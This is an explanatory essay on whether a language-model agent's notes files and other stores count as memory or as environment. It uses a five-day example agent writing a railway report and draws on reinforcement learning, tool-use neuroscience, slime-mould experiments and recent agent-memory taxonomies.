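# Where a Digital Agent's Memory Ends and Its Environment Begins

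## Agents, memory and action, and an example to work with

A software agent is a program that takes in information and chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text, and some work on a single task for days. The model on its own retains nothing between calls, so these agents keep written notes. If an agent writes a line to a file on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, this could count as remembering, or as acting on the world by changing a file and then observing the result.

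Both descriptions fit everything that happens on the computer. Researchers are also still debating the question. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) argues from experiments with learning agents that an environment can serve as a form of memory. The question is difficult partly because its terms come from several fields that use them differently.

### The parts of an agent

The standard picture of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside the agent that it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives some information about the environment's state, called an observation, and selects an action on that basis. One step later, partly because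 of that action, it receives a reward and faces a new state. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. The agent-environment boundary separates the parts of the system that belong to the agent from those that belong to the environment. This picture applies to both a bioreactor controller and a robot that collects drinks cans, but someone has to decide first where the boundary lies.

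A language-model agent has more parts to assign. Its model's weights are the numbers that largely determine what output a given input produces. Training adjusts them repeatedly, as the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, but they normally stay fixed while the agent works. The context window is the limited text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the output itself as part of that text. Nothing outside the weights and the context window influences the next word. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls language models stateless, meaning that they carry no information from one call to the next.

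The harness, which some engineers call the scaffold, is an ordinary program that calls the model, fills its context window and carries out its requests. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the parts of one harness: the fixed text that opens every call, the code that recognises requests in the model's output and routes them, and the code that extracts a final answer.

A tool is a program or service that the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes how a call works. The model produces output in a set format, usually a snippet of structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. To read a file, for example, the model outputs a request and later receives the file's text in its context window, without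 ever accessing the file directly.

The remaining term is *store*, which means anything that holds information over time, whether it counts as memory or environment. A neutral term is useful because the usual definitions lean toward environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can, among other things, interact with its environment, and its first example of doing so is creating files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same example. Read literally, both definitions make every note an agent writes an action on the world, but an illustration in a glossary is weak support for that conclusion.

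### What the definition of memory leaves open

Psychologists usually explain memory as three stages. Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* traces this scheme to Melton in 1963 and treats all three stages as necessary. Encoding is the initial learning of information, storage is keeping it over time, and retrieval is accessing it when needed. Someone who meets a woman at a party encodes her name, stores it for a week, and retrieves it when they see her face again.

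An agent's notes file easily meets the definition. Writing a line encodes the information, the disk stores it, and reading the file retrieves it. But a shopping list also meets the definition, and so does a public library, at least for a person who has put a book into it. They qualify because the definition requires these three steps but doesn't restrict where the information is stored.

Writers on human memory have noticed the gap. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* separates internal from external memory, and counts cave paintings and marked bones at least 30,000 years old as ways of storing information in the environment. Zlotnik and Vansintjan (2019), in *Memory*, define memory as the capacity to store and retrieve information, then ask whether everything then counts as memory. They answer that memory still requires incorporation, in which one process takes another into itself and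 both change permanently. This requirement does restrict what counts as memory, but it does not follow from the three stages.

The same gap appears in the mathematics of software agents. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input xₜ. The operation R reads relevant material from the memory Mₜ, and the policy π combines the input, this material and the current goals gₜ into an action aₜ. The operation U then revises the memory using the input, the action, the environment's feedback oₜ and any reward-like signal rₜ. Memory and environment have separate symbols here, and reading from memory comes before the action.

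In many working agents the two overlap. Du also describes designs that offer the memory operations to the model as tool calls and let it decide when to make them. In such a design, the request to read the notes is an output of the policy, so it is an action aₜ. The text of the notes comes back as a tool result, which Du lists among the inputs, so it is also xₜ₊₁. The same sentence from a file can therefore enter the equations as recalled memory or as fresh input, and the equations don't determine which.

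### The example agent

The example agent spends five days writing a research report on the closure of rural railway lines. It runs on a language model inside a harness, which starts a new session with a fresh context window each morning. It has the following stores and tools.

| Part | What it holds | What can change it during the five days | Does the content last overnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Nothing | Yes |
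| Context window | The text of the current session | The model's output and the harness | No |
| Private notes file | The agent's notes on its progress | The agent alone | Yes |
| Shared document | The draft report | The agent and two human editors | Yes |
| Internet archive | Saved web pages, open to search | The archive's operators, never the agent | Yes |
| Calculator | Nothing after it returns an answer | Does not apply | No |
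| Email tool | Access to a mailbox | The agent and anyone who writes to it | Yes |

This arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes several agents sharing an organisation-wide store that they can only read and stores for individual users that they can both read and write to. Here is what the example agent does on Wednesday, the third day.

1. At nine the harness opens a session and places the standing instructions, the task and the list of tools in the context window. Nothing from Tuesday is there. The model's first output is a request to read the notes file, because the instructions require it. (The instruction is realistic: Anthropic's *Memory tool* adds one automatically, which tells the model to look at its memory files before doing anything else and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment.) The harness returns the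 file's text, including a line from Tuesday: two sources disagree about passenger numbers in 1962. The agent has recalled a problem, or it has queried a file system and observed the reply.

2. Next it opens the shared document. Overnight one editor cut a paragraph that the agent wrote on Tuesday and added a sentence of her own. For the agent to meet its own surviving sentences again looks something like recall. The editor's sentence is news from outside. A single read delivers both, and unless the document records who wrote what, the agent has no way to tell them apart.

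3. The notes give the address of an archive page that the agent read on Monday, and it fetches the page again. On one description it is retrieving something it once learned, with the archive as the storage. On the other it is consulting a library. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter, takes the second view of such cases and lists information from a web page among the stimuli that reach an agent from outside. What the agent itself encoded on Monday was only the address.

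4. While drafting, the model supplies the year of a railway act with no tool call at all. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls knowledge of this sort parametric memory, since it sits in the model's parameters. "Memory" seems the natural word, although the encoding took place in training, before anyone had assigned the report. Even here a description in terms of action is available. The year is now text in the context window, which the model will read at its next step, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows for purely mental actions, such as choosing what to think about.

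5. The agent sends two passenger figures, 48,000 and 31,200, to the calculator and gets back a fall of 35 per cent. The calculator keeps nothing, so it has no claim to be memory. What remains open is whether the sum was a step in the agent's own thinking or a question that it put to a device outside.

6. In the early afternoon the context window is nearly full. Software outside the model replaces the morning's exchanges with a summary, a procedure that Anthropic calls compaction. Some details disappear. The agent has forgotten them, in one sense, yet it chose nothing and called no tool. If the context window is part of the agent, then something outside the agent has just edited its memory.

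7. The agent emails a railway museum to ask which of the two 1962 figures is right. Almost anyone would call that an action. But the museum's reply arrives on Thursday with the original question quoted beneath it, and Thursday's context window has no trace of the message. The agent learns from the quotation what it asked the day before, so the mailbox has carried its own words across the night.

8. Two writes close the day. A corrected paragraph goes into the shared document, and a list of finished and unfinished work goes into the notes file. Each is a tool call that gives a location and some text, and the harness carries out both in the same way. A person who saw the two calls with the file names blanked out would have to guess from the wording which one was the work and which one was the reminder.

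### Two places to draw the line

One option, the narrow boundary, puts only the model and its context window inside the agent. Every tool call crosses this boundary, so reading the notes at nine o'clock is an action followed by an observation, just like searching the archive. On this view, the agent's memory consists of its weights and whatever text is in the context window, so it starts Wednesday knowing nothing about Tuesday until it reads the notes.

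A wide boundary also includes some stores outside the model. If the notes file is inside the boundary, the nine o'clock reading is retrieval, an internal event, and the agent still knows on Wednesday what it knew on Tuesday. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to this view when it describes memory as persistent state that can be written and retrieved outside the model. Unlike the narrow boundary, a wide one can be drawn in many places. One person may add only the notes file, while another may see no good reason to leave out the shared document. Designers' labels are little help in choosing between them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), for example, calls externally stored text "long-term memory" but also gives a file system as its example of an environment.

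Sutton and Barto write in their chapter that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and that in practice choosing a task fixes it. Someone working with a particular agent probably has one of three purposes.

Someone designing an agent has to decide who may write to each store, how long its contents last, and how far the agent should rely on them. Du warns that one bad write can spoil a store for many steps. If the example agent treats its notes file as memory, it will tend to take Tuesday's line about the passenger figures as its own earlier conclusion. Treating the file as part of the environment gives it a reason to check the line as it would any other document.

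Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together, and it defines the outcome of a trial as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. To measure what the example agent can do, a tester therefore has to decide whether its three days of notes are part of what is being tested or part of the environment, which should be the same at the start of every trial. This decision can change the score substantially. Du reports that on a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, completion was over 80 per cent for an agent with active memory and roughly 45 per cent for a system that relied on a long context window alone.

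Or they may want to say what the agent is. If an engineer replaces the model with a newer one on Wednesday night and leaves the notes file alone, then on the narrow boundary a different agent starts work on Thursday and reads its predecessor's notes. On a wide boundary, it is arguably the same agent with a new model. If the engineer instead keeps the model and deletes the notes, the agent on the narrow boundary is unchanged but has lost a document, while on the wide boundary it has lost most of what it knew about its own work.

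## What a body settles for humans and robots

The human body usually makes it clear where a person ends, so we can ask what someone remembers without settling that question first. The body is one continuous object whose parts move together. Its eyes, ears and hands stay in fixed places, so an observer knows where information enters and where actions come from. People also have private access to their own memories, so a stranger can read someone's diary but can't look up what that person recalls. The body maintains its own boundary too, since skin heals after a cut, while a torn coat stays torn until somebody mends it. These features make it easy to say that a memory is part of the person and a diary is something the person owns.

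A robot is also one object, and its sensors and limbs have fixed positions. Its memory is much less private, since an engineer with a cable can read, copy or overwrite whatever its controller has recorded. It also doesn't maintain its own boundary. The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* can drive back to its base to recharge, but it can't repair a worn gripper, and if its battery runs flat it has to wait for someone to rescue it.

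### Drawing the line inside the body

Sutton and Barto usually draw a robot's agent-environment boundary inside its casing, although the casing looks like the natural place for it. They count a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware as environment, along with the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal, because the agent cannot change them arbitrarily. They also place the reward outside the agent, although a brain or a controller presumably computes it inside the body.

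The can-collecting robot's battery is inside its body but still belongs to the environment, because the robot's decision maker cannot set the charge. The decision maker observes only whether the charge is high or low. When the charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. If it searches, the charge stays low with probability β and the battery runs flat with probability 1 − β. The decision maker can only learn how its choices tend to change the charge, much as it might learn how often people bring it cans.

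A single body can also hold several agents. In a complicated robot, one agent may make high-level decisions that form part of the state a lower-level agent responds to. The lower-level agent's environment then includes another agent in the same body.

A store therefore isn't memory just because it is inside the body. If a battery inside the casing can be part of the environment, so can a disk. The example agent's notes file might be on the same disk as the harness, but that wouldn't be a reason to call the file memory.

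### Four places to put the line in driving

In an exercise about driving a car, Sutton and Barto offer four places to draw the line between agent and environment, but they give no answer. The last column below shows what each choice leaves outside the agent.

| Where the line falls | The agent's actions | What lies outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | Muscle twitches that control the limbs | Limbs, car and road |
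| Pedals and steering wheel | Accelerating, braking, steering | Car and road |
| Tyres | Torques on the tyres | Road |
| Destination | Choices of where to drive | Whatever carries out the choice, including skill at the wheel |

Suppose a car's brakes are worn. If we draw the line between agent and environment at the pedals, the driver brakes correctly but the environment responds badly, so a sensible driver learns to brake earlier. If we draw it at the tyres, the brakes are part of the agent, and the same wear has made the agent worse at stopping.

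The choice of location is free until someone has a purpose, and after that some locations are plainly worse than others. A driving instructor has good reason to choose the pedals, because that is where a pupil goes wrong. An engineer who works on skidding needs the tyres, and a taxi firm mostly cares about destinations. So neither option in the exercise, that there is a fundamental reason to prefer one location or that the choice is free, seems quite right.

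The example agent's actions could likewise be the text the model produces, the tool calls the harness carries out, the finished paragraphs in the shared document, or the decision about which railway line to cover next. If its actions are tool calls, the notes file is outside the agent, as the car is outside a driver whose actions are muscle movements. If its actions are finished paragraphs, reading the notes is a step in producing a paragraph and happens inside the agent. Two people who disagree about whether the notes are memory may have different actions in mind.

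### Sticks and rakes

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example in which the boundary between a person and the environment extends past the skin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* from a 1967 essay about Bohr. When a person holds a stick, the activity determines whether the stick counts as part of that person's means of acting and observing. Someone tapping along a dark corridor uses the tip of the stick to find the wall, while someone checking the stick for cracks is looking at an object. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. However, Bohr's example is only an intuition, and it leaves open whether anything in the person changes when the stick goes from object to instrument.

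Atsushi Iriki's group looked for such a change in macaques. They trained the monkeys to retrieve distant objects with a rake and recorded from neurones in a part of the brain where touch and vision signals converge. *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996) reports many neurones there that responded to both senses and appeared to represent the hand. During tool use, the region in which a visible object triggered these neurones expanded to include the entire length of the rake or the whole area the monkey could now reach.

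*Tools for the body (schema)*, a 2004 review by Maravita and Iriki, describes monkeys that trained for about two weeks to use a rake. After they had raked in food pellets from beyond arm's reach for five minutes, the visual regions of some neurones had spread along the tool. These regions did not spread when a monkey merely held the rake. The visual regions of neurones that responded to touch on the fingers did not spread either, perhaps because a rake lengthens the arm's reach without adding to the fingers' grip.

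The review also describes a patient, P.P., whose brain damage distorted her perception of the space close to her body. She marked the middle of nearby lines too far to the right, but she was accurate when she used a laser pointer on lines beyond her reach. When she used a long stick on the distant lines instead, the error came back, as if the stick had made the far space near.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues reported that using a mechanical grabber affects how people move their arms, an effect of tool use that they said nobody had yet shown. In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib objected that the brain might have altered its map of the surrounding space rather than its map of the body. Maravita, in the same article,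 called the result robust.

These experiments are about reaching and perceiving. A rake stores nothing, so someone who argues from them that a notebook can be part of a person's memory still needs evidence about notebooks. The experiments do make it harder to claim that what the brain treats as the body ends at the skin. They also found that passively holding a tool made no difference until the tool was used. This may be a useful hint for the example agent, since access to a store might matter less than what the agent does with it.

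### Moves that gain information

People act on things to make their own thinking easier. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) calls this epistemic action and defines it as physical action whose primary function is to reduce the memory a mental computation needs, the number of steps it takes, or its chance of error. A pragmatic action primarily serves to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. For example, putting a key in a shoe as a reminder is epistemic, while opening the door with it is pragmatic.

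They studied the difference in Tetris, a video game in which shapes fall one at a time and the player turns and shifts them to fill rows. Their software logged every keystroke. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, an earlier paper on the project, draws on data from more than 30 players. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average, but players turned such shapes more than that. They sometimes turned a shape before all of it was on the screen, which revealed the full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to more than one shape.

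Before about 1 per cent of drops, players also moved the shape to the side wall and back, apparently to count columns. Intermediate players usually dropped a shape from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 after making this check. That fits the explanation, because the column is harder to judge from higher up.

Turning a shape on the screen probably helps because it is faster than turning it mentally. A quarter turn on the screen can take as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas Kirsh and Maglio estimate 800 to 1,200 milliseconds for the same turn in the head. Their estimate is rough because it comes from a pilot test with three players, but turning on the screen would still be faster even if the estimate were a good deal too high.

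Later evidence weakens the claim that such moves are part of skilled play. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players, most of them from tournaments at a fan convention. They applied five criteria for spotting these moves, and by every one the best players made few of them. One player scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 shapes and never made the wall check. Destefano and colleagues also point out that a log can't reveal intentions, so a shape that goes to the wall and back may only mean that the player had a change of plan. Their version of the game displayed each shape whole from the start, however, so it could not test the early turns, which are probably Kirsh and Maglio's best evidence. (Destefano and colleagues would not count those turns anyway, since no amount of thinking could reveal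 a hidden part.)

Most of these moves replace mental work and have little to do with keeping information over time. The key in the shoe is a much better example of memory, but it is an illustration that neither team tested. The distinction is still useful for the example agent. Adding its unfinished work to the notes file is an epistemic action, while correcting a paragraph in the shared document is a pragmatic one. An action on the world can therefore also serve the agent's memory, so needing a tool call to reach the notes is not an argument against calling them memory. This falls well short of showing that they are memory, because the email to the railway museum is epistemic too, and few people would say that the museum is part of what the agent remembers.

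### Trails and saved facts

Slime moulds do store information outside their bodies. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain, and it leaves a mat of nonliving slime wherever it crawls. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues first gave 40 of these cells a choice between two arms of a maze. Both arms led to the same food, but one had slime on it, and 39 cells took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the cells still went ahead and showed no preference.

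In the main experiment, a U-shaped barrier stood between the cell and a well of sugar solution, so a cell that headed straight for the sugar ended up in a dead end. On clean agar jelly, 23 of 24 cells reached the sugar within 120 hours. On agar that other slime moulds had coated, where a cell's own trail no longer stood out, only 8 of 24 did. Cells on the coated agar also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. The team then removed the barrier and found no evidence that the coating slowed the cells, so the coating probably did not interfere with their ability to sense the sugar.

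Reid and colleagues call the trail an externalised memory, using a definition of memory as storage and retrieval that would also include a shopping list. Their experiment is good evidence that the trail carries information about where the cell has been and that the cell navigates worse without it. It doesn't show that the cell can tell its own past from another's, because the slime in the maze came from a separate culture of the same laboratory stock and the cells still avoided it. A mark that works regardless of who left it could be part of the environment, like a road sign, rather than a memory. The example agent has a similar difficulty with the shared document, where its own sentences and an editor's may look alike.

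Slime moulds also seem to store information inside their bodies. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of their cognition, describes tubes that thicken near food, recording where it was. The body marks a real difference between these tubes, which are part of the cell, and the trail the mould leaves on the ground, though both fit the definition of memory.

The closest experiments in humans concern facts that people expect to find stored. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four such experiments in 2011. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements later recalled more than those who believed it would save them. Another suggested that difficult questions make people think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated that experiment with a larger sample in 2018 and did not find the effect. Their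 result doesn't bear directly on the recall finding, but it is a reason for some caution about all four experiments.

If the recall result is sound, people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep for them. This fits the view that the saved file has become part of their memory, but it fits equally well the view that the file is a dependable part of the world, like a public clock that saves people from keeping track of the time. The experiment can't decide between these views because it measures what is left in the head, and both predict the same result.

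### What a digital agent lacks

The example agent has no body and is easy to copy. On Wednesday night, an engineer could duplicate the harness and the notes file, then start two sessions on Thursday morning. Both would read Tuesday's line about the 1962 passenger numbers, and each would have an equal claim to have written it. The closest natural example is again the slime mould. *The role of active movement in fungal ecology and community assembly* notes that one individual can become several, which move independently and can later merge. *On Having No Head* describes a study in which two slime moulds made from one kept exploring in similar ways, which suggests that they shared a memory from before the split. But a slime mould has to divide its own body, and an observer can still point to each half, whereas the engineer could copy the files a thousand times and leave the originals intact.

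The agent can also run on several machines. The model may be in one company's data centre, the harness on an editor's laptop and the notes file with a storage provider in another country. Two calls to the model a minute apart may go to different computers, each of which also serves other users. A boundary around all this hardware would include much that has nothing to do with railways, while a boundary around any single machine would leave out most of the agent.

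Finally, the agent's own records and other people's are the same kind of file, and the model receives both as text from tool calls. A person, by contrast, rarely mistakes a page of someone else's diary for a recollection. A permission keeps the agent's notes file private, and an administrator can change it in a minute. If the editors gained write access on Wednesday night and altered the line about 1962, the file could look ordinary on Thursday. To decide where this agent's memory ends, someone has to start by finding out who can write to each of its stores.

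## Listing an agent's stores and how designers label them

Who can write to a store is the first of five questions that bring out most of the differences between an agent's stores.

1. Who can write to it?
2. Who can read it?
3. How long does its content last?
4. Does its content reach the model automatically, or only when the model requests it?
5. Who manages it, in the sense of deciding what to keep, shorten or delete: the model, the harness or someone else?

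For the first two questions, recording who can write or read is safer than recording who is supposed to. Here are the answers for the example agent. The calculator has no row because it stores nothing.

| Store | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts | How it reaches the model | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody during the five days | The model uses them but cannot read them as text | Until the developer replaces the model | Automatically, in every output | The developer |
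| Context window | The model and the harness | The model and the harness | One session at most | Automatically | The harness |
| Standing instructions | Whoever runs the agent | The model and whoever runs the agent | Until someone edits them | Automatically, each morning | Whoever runs the agent |
| Private notes file | The agent, or an administrator who changes the permissions | The same | All five days | On request | The model |
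| Shared document | The agent and two editors | The same | All five days and after | On request | The model and the editors |
| Internet archive | Its operators | Anyone | Until its operators remove a page | On request | Its operators |
| Mailbox | The agent and anyone who writes to it | The agent and whoever runs the account | Until someone deletes a message | On request | The model and whoever runs the account |

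The standing instructions are easy to overlook because the agent never opens them. But the harness has to store them overnight, and one of them is the reason the model reads its notes at nine o'clock. Deleting that instruction could stop the agent from reading its notes, even with the notes file intact.

### Automatic and requested content

*Agent Memory Patterns*, a practical guide for agent builders, describes three kinds of memory that an agent can change, which differ mainly in how they reach the model. Memory blocks are short pieces of text that the harness includes in every prompt. Files stay outside the context window until the model retrieves them, so the model needs tools for finding, reading and writing them. Skills are folders of instructions and data that combine the two methods. Each skill's name and description are always in the prompt, but the rest is added only if the model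 opens the folder.

Requested content is useful only if the model realises that it should make the request. The guide therefore suggests moving text from a file into a block when a designer can't risk the agent forgetting to read it. Blocks have a cost too. The guide recommends keeping them under 5,000 characters, and probably under 500, because large ones tend to confuse the agent. (This advice comes from experience of building agents, and the guide gives no measurements.)

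The example agent's notes file is somewhere between a block and an ordinary file. The model sees its contents only on request, but the standing instructions make sure it requests them every morning. They don't guarantee a second reading, so if the afternoon's compaction drops the line about passenger numbers in 1962, the model has to reopen the file without being prompted.

The guide also recommends a log in which the harness records every message and tool call. The model has no part in writing this log, and the agent can read it to check what it did. With such a log, the example agent could have found out on Thursday morning that it had emailed the railway museum, without waiting for the reply to quote its question.

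### Memory management that the model never sees

The model receives the context window more directly than any other store, but it may have no control over what happens to that window. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) describes a compaction system he built to run outside the agent. A second program counts the tokens (the small units of text a model processes) in each call. Once the count passes a threshold, the program pauses the agent, has another model write a summary to replace the contents of the context window, and lets the agent continue.

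In a test, Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message would trigger compaction. He then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, and it said no. It could accurately describe the summary in its context window, but called it a briefing that the system had provided at the start of the conversation. When Waites added the number of compactions so far to the prompt, the same model answered correctly.

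One informal conversation doesn't show how often models make this mistake, and the correct answer required only reading the new line. Still, the mistake is a good reason not to fill in the inventory by asking the agent. Someone has to read the harness's code, or at least its logs, to find out what changes the context window and when.

Waites also lets the agent or its user pin a document, which compaction then restores word for word. The harness still decides when to compact, but the model has some influence over what survives. If the example agent had this option, the last column would need to list more than "the harness" for its context window.

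### Labels that depend on the action

Designers who agree on every answer in the inventory can still label the same store differently. One common approach is to classify the actions an agent takes on its stores, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* does in its CoALA framework. Internal actions include retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, learning, which writes to it, and reasoning, which updates short-term working memory. External actions affect or consult the outside world, including people, websites and machines. If the notes file is long-term memory, the example agent performs retrieval at nine o'clock and learning when it writes its list at the end of the day. Fetching a page from the archive is an external action.

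These labels help a designer decide what an agent may do with each store. In CoALA's example, a shopping assistant can read and write its records of past customers but can only read the list of items for sale and its own code.

The labels don't help much with deciding what counts as memory, because a designer must decide that before applying them. CoALA treats Wikipedia as a memory when a system retrieves passages from it to answer questions, but as a digital environment when an agent called ReAct looks things up through Wikipedia's programming interface. CoALA acknowledges the difficulty and suggests judging such cases by how much the agent controls the store and how closely the parts depend on each other. It also allows designers to choose whichever description they find useful, as long as they use it consistently.

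Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, define memory by three operations:

Mᶠₜ₊₁ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = E(Mᶠₜ₊₁)

mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

Here Mₜ is the memory at step t, and φₜ is what the agent has just produced or received, such as a tool result or a partial plan. Formation, F, selects what might be useful later and adds these candidates to the memory, giving Mᶠₜ₊₁. Evolution, E, merges the candidates with the existing memory, resolves conflicts and discards what has little value. Retrieval, R, uses the current observation oₜ and the task Q to select mₜ, the part of the memory that the policy receives. These operations need not run at every step. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, much as the example agent does each morning.

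Like the psychologists' three stages, the definition does not restrict where memory is stored, so a plain text buffer qualifies. Yet in their list of agent actions, Hu and colleagues classify modifying a shared memory buffer as direct manipulation of the external environment, alongside editing a software repository. This is probably because the buffer is shared, so a write by one agent changes what the others observe. The label makes that effect clear but obscures the fact that the writer may later read its own text. When the example agent corrects a paragraph in the shared document, it changes what the editors will see and what it will see itself on Thursday.

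Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, do without a separate category for memory. CUAWright is a small harness in which the model does everything by typing commands into a terminal. Its designers divide the state of the environment into two parts:

sₜ = (xₜ, fₜ)

The first part, xₜ, is the state of the applications and the operating system, and the second, fₜ, is the state of the file system. The agent's workspace is part of fₜ, so its notes are by definition part of the environment. The agent saves or deletes a note with the same kind of command it uses to operate an application.

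This label accurately describes what the computer does and keeps the harness simple, but it hides what the files are for. A careless command can delete the agent's notes as easily as a customer's spreadsheet, and the formalism doesn't distinguish between the two losses.

The agent's performance depends heavily on the notes and other files in its workspace, even though they count as environment. Lu and colleagues tested CUAWright on 105 desktop tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent fully completed 27.6 per cent of them with a file system and 15.5 per cent without one. It also builds small programs in its workspace, so the loss of its notes may explain only part of the drop.

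### Labels that depend on location

"External" can mean outside the agent or outside the model, and the two are easy to confuse. CoALA's external actions reach outside the agent. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines external memory as anything that stores knowledge or past experience outside the model's parameters or state. It defines internal memory as the information in the weights and in the temporary states the model computes while producing an output. The two papers therefore don't conflict if the example agent's notes file is external memory that the agent reaches through an internal action.

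Huang and colleagues' division is useful for comparing trade-offs. A designer can update external memory without retraining the model, but lookups take time and may return irrelevant material. The model can use knowledge in its weights without a lookup, but changing that knowledge takes a lot of computation and can damage other things the model has learned.

The division is much less useful for deciding whose memory something is. The notes file, the shared document, the mailbox and the archive are all outside the model, so all four could be labelled external memory. Huang and colleagues add that the agent can read from and write to external memory, which would exclude the archive but still include the editors' sentences in the shared document. They also report that developers increasingly train models to manage memory, so an upgrade may change what manages a file.

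*Externalization in LLM Agents* places memory outside the model but inside the harness, and argues that a practical agent is best understood as a model operating within a harness. It lists four kinds of content that such memory can hold. For the example agent, they might look like this:

- Working context, the live state of the current task, would include the list of unfinished sections.
- Episodic experience, a record of earlier attempts, would include a note that a search for the 1962 figures found two conflicting sources.
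- Semantic knowledge, which holds beyond any single attempt, would include a rule that passenger figures from different sources may not be comparable.
- Personalized memory, which concerns particular users, would include one editor's preference for short paragraphs.

This scheme is meant to explain why agents often become more reliable when their designers change the software around the model but not the model itself. The review calls the boundary between agent and environment a design choice that affects performance.

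It also distinguishes receiving information from remembering it. A tool result becomes memory only when the system puts it into a regular form and writes it to a lasting store. On this view, the museum's reply, which the model reads on Thursday, becomes memory only if the agent copies the correct figure into its notes. This is a sensible rule for a designer who wants to know what the agent will still have tomorrow. It fits the mailbox less well, because the mailbox keeps the reply even if the agent does nothing with it.

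### A prompt outside the model

All these schemes assume that the prompt, at least, goes straight to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which the harness instead stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The main model first receives only a short description of this variable, such as its length, its opening words and how to read parts of it. The model then writes code to search the prompt or split it into pieces. The code can also call a language model on each piece and store the answers in new variables. The main model sees only a brief extract of what the code prints. When the code sets a variable called Final, the harness returns its value as the answer.

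Zhang and colleagues call the prompt part of the environment because treating it that way gets round the limit on the context window. In one test, GPT-5 had to answer questions from 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, but it can take in only 272,000. On its own it scored zero. Within the recursive design it answered 91.3 per cent correctly, or 88.0 per cent if its code couldn't call other models.

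Moving the prompt outside doesn't always help by itself. Another test required the model to classify and count nearly every entry in a 131,000-token text, which fit in the context window. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on its own and 56.0 with the full design, but only 36.0 when its code couldn't call other models.

From the user's side, the whole system behaves like an ordinary language model, taking in text and returning text, so the user would reasonably say that the prompt went into the model. The word "environment" is correct only from the main model's position, and it hides the fact that this environment is inside the system the user is talking to. If the example agent ran on such a design, even its standing instructions could start the day outside the narrow boundary, and the model would have to write code to find the instruction to read its notes.

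Some writers on agent design hold that one component can be both a tool and part of the harness, and the programming environment is an example. The main model uses it as a tool, sending it code and receiving results, but it also serves as a harness for the models that the code calls, because it fills their context windows and collects their outputs. A notes file can have both roles even with only one model. The model reaches the file through tool calls, but the file's text helps determine what the model does next, which is part of what a harness does.

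## Testing a store by what the agent controls

The best-known test for placing the agent-environment boundary is what the agent can control. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and they apply this rule to everything, including a robot's motors. They don't define "arbitrarily", but a natural reading is that the agent can put the thing into any state it chooses at any time.

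The rule depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. Sutton and Barto's example is a Rubik's cube, which someone may understand completely and still be unable to solve. The example agent's calculator is similar. The model may be able to work out that a drop from 48,000 passengers to 31,200 is 35 per cent, but it can't make the calculator return 40. The notes file is the opposite case, because at nine on Wednesday the model doesn't yet know what the file contains but could replace every word with one tool call.

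| Store | What the agent can change | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | Environment |
| Context window | It can add text, but the harness also adds and removes text | Environment |
| Standing instructions | Nothing | Environment |
| Private notes file | Every word, at any time | Can be inside the agent |
| Shared document | Every word, until an editor changes it again | Environment |
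| Internet archive | Nothing | Environment |
| Mailbox | What it sends, but not what arrives | Environment |

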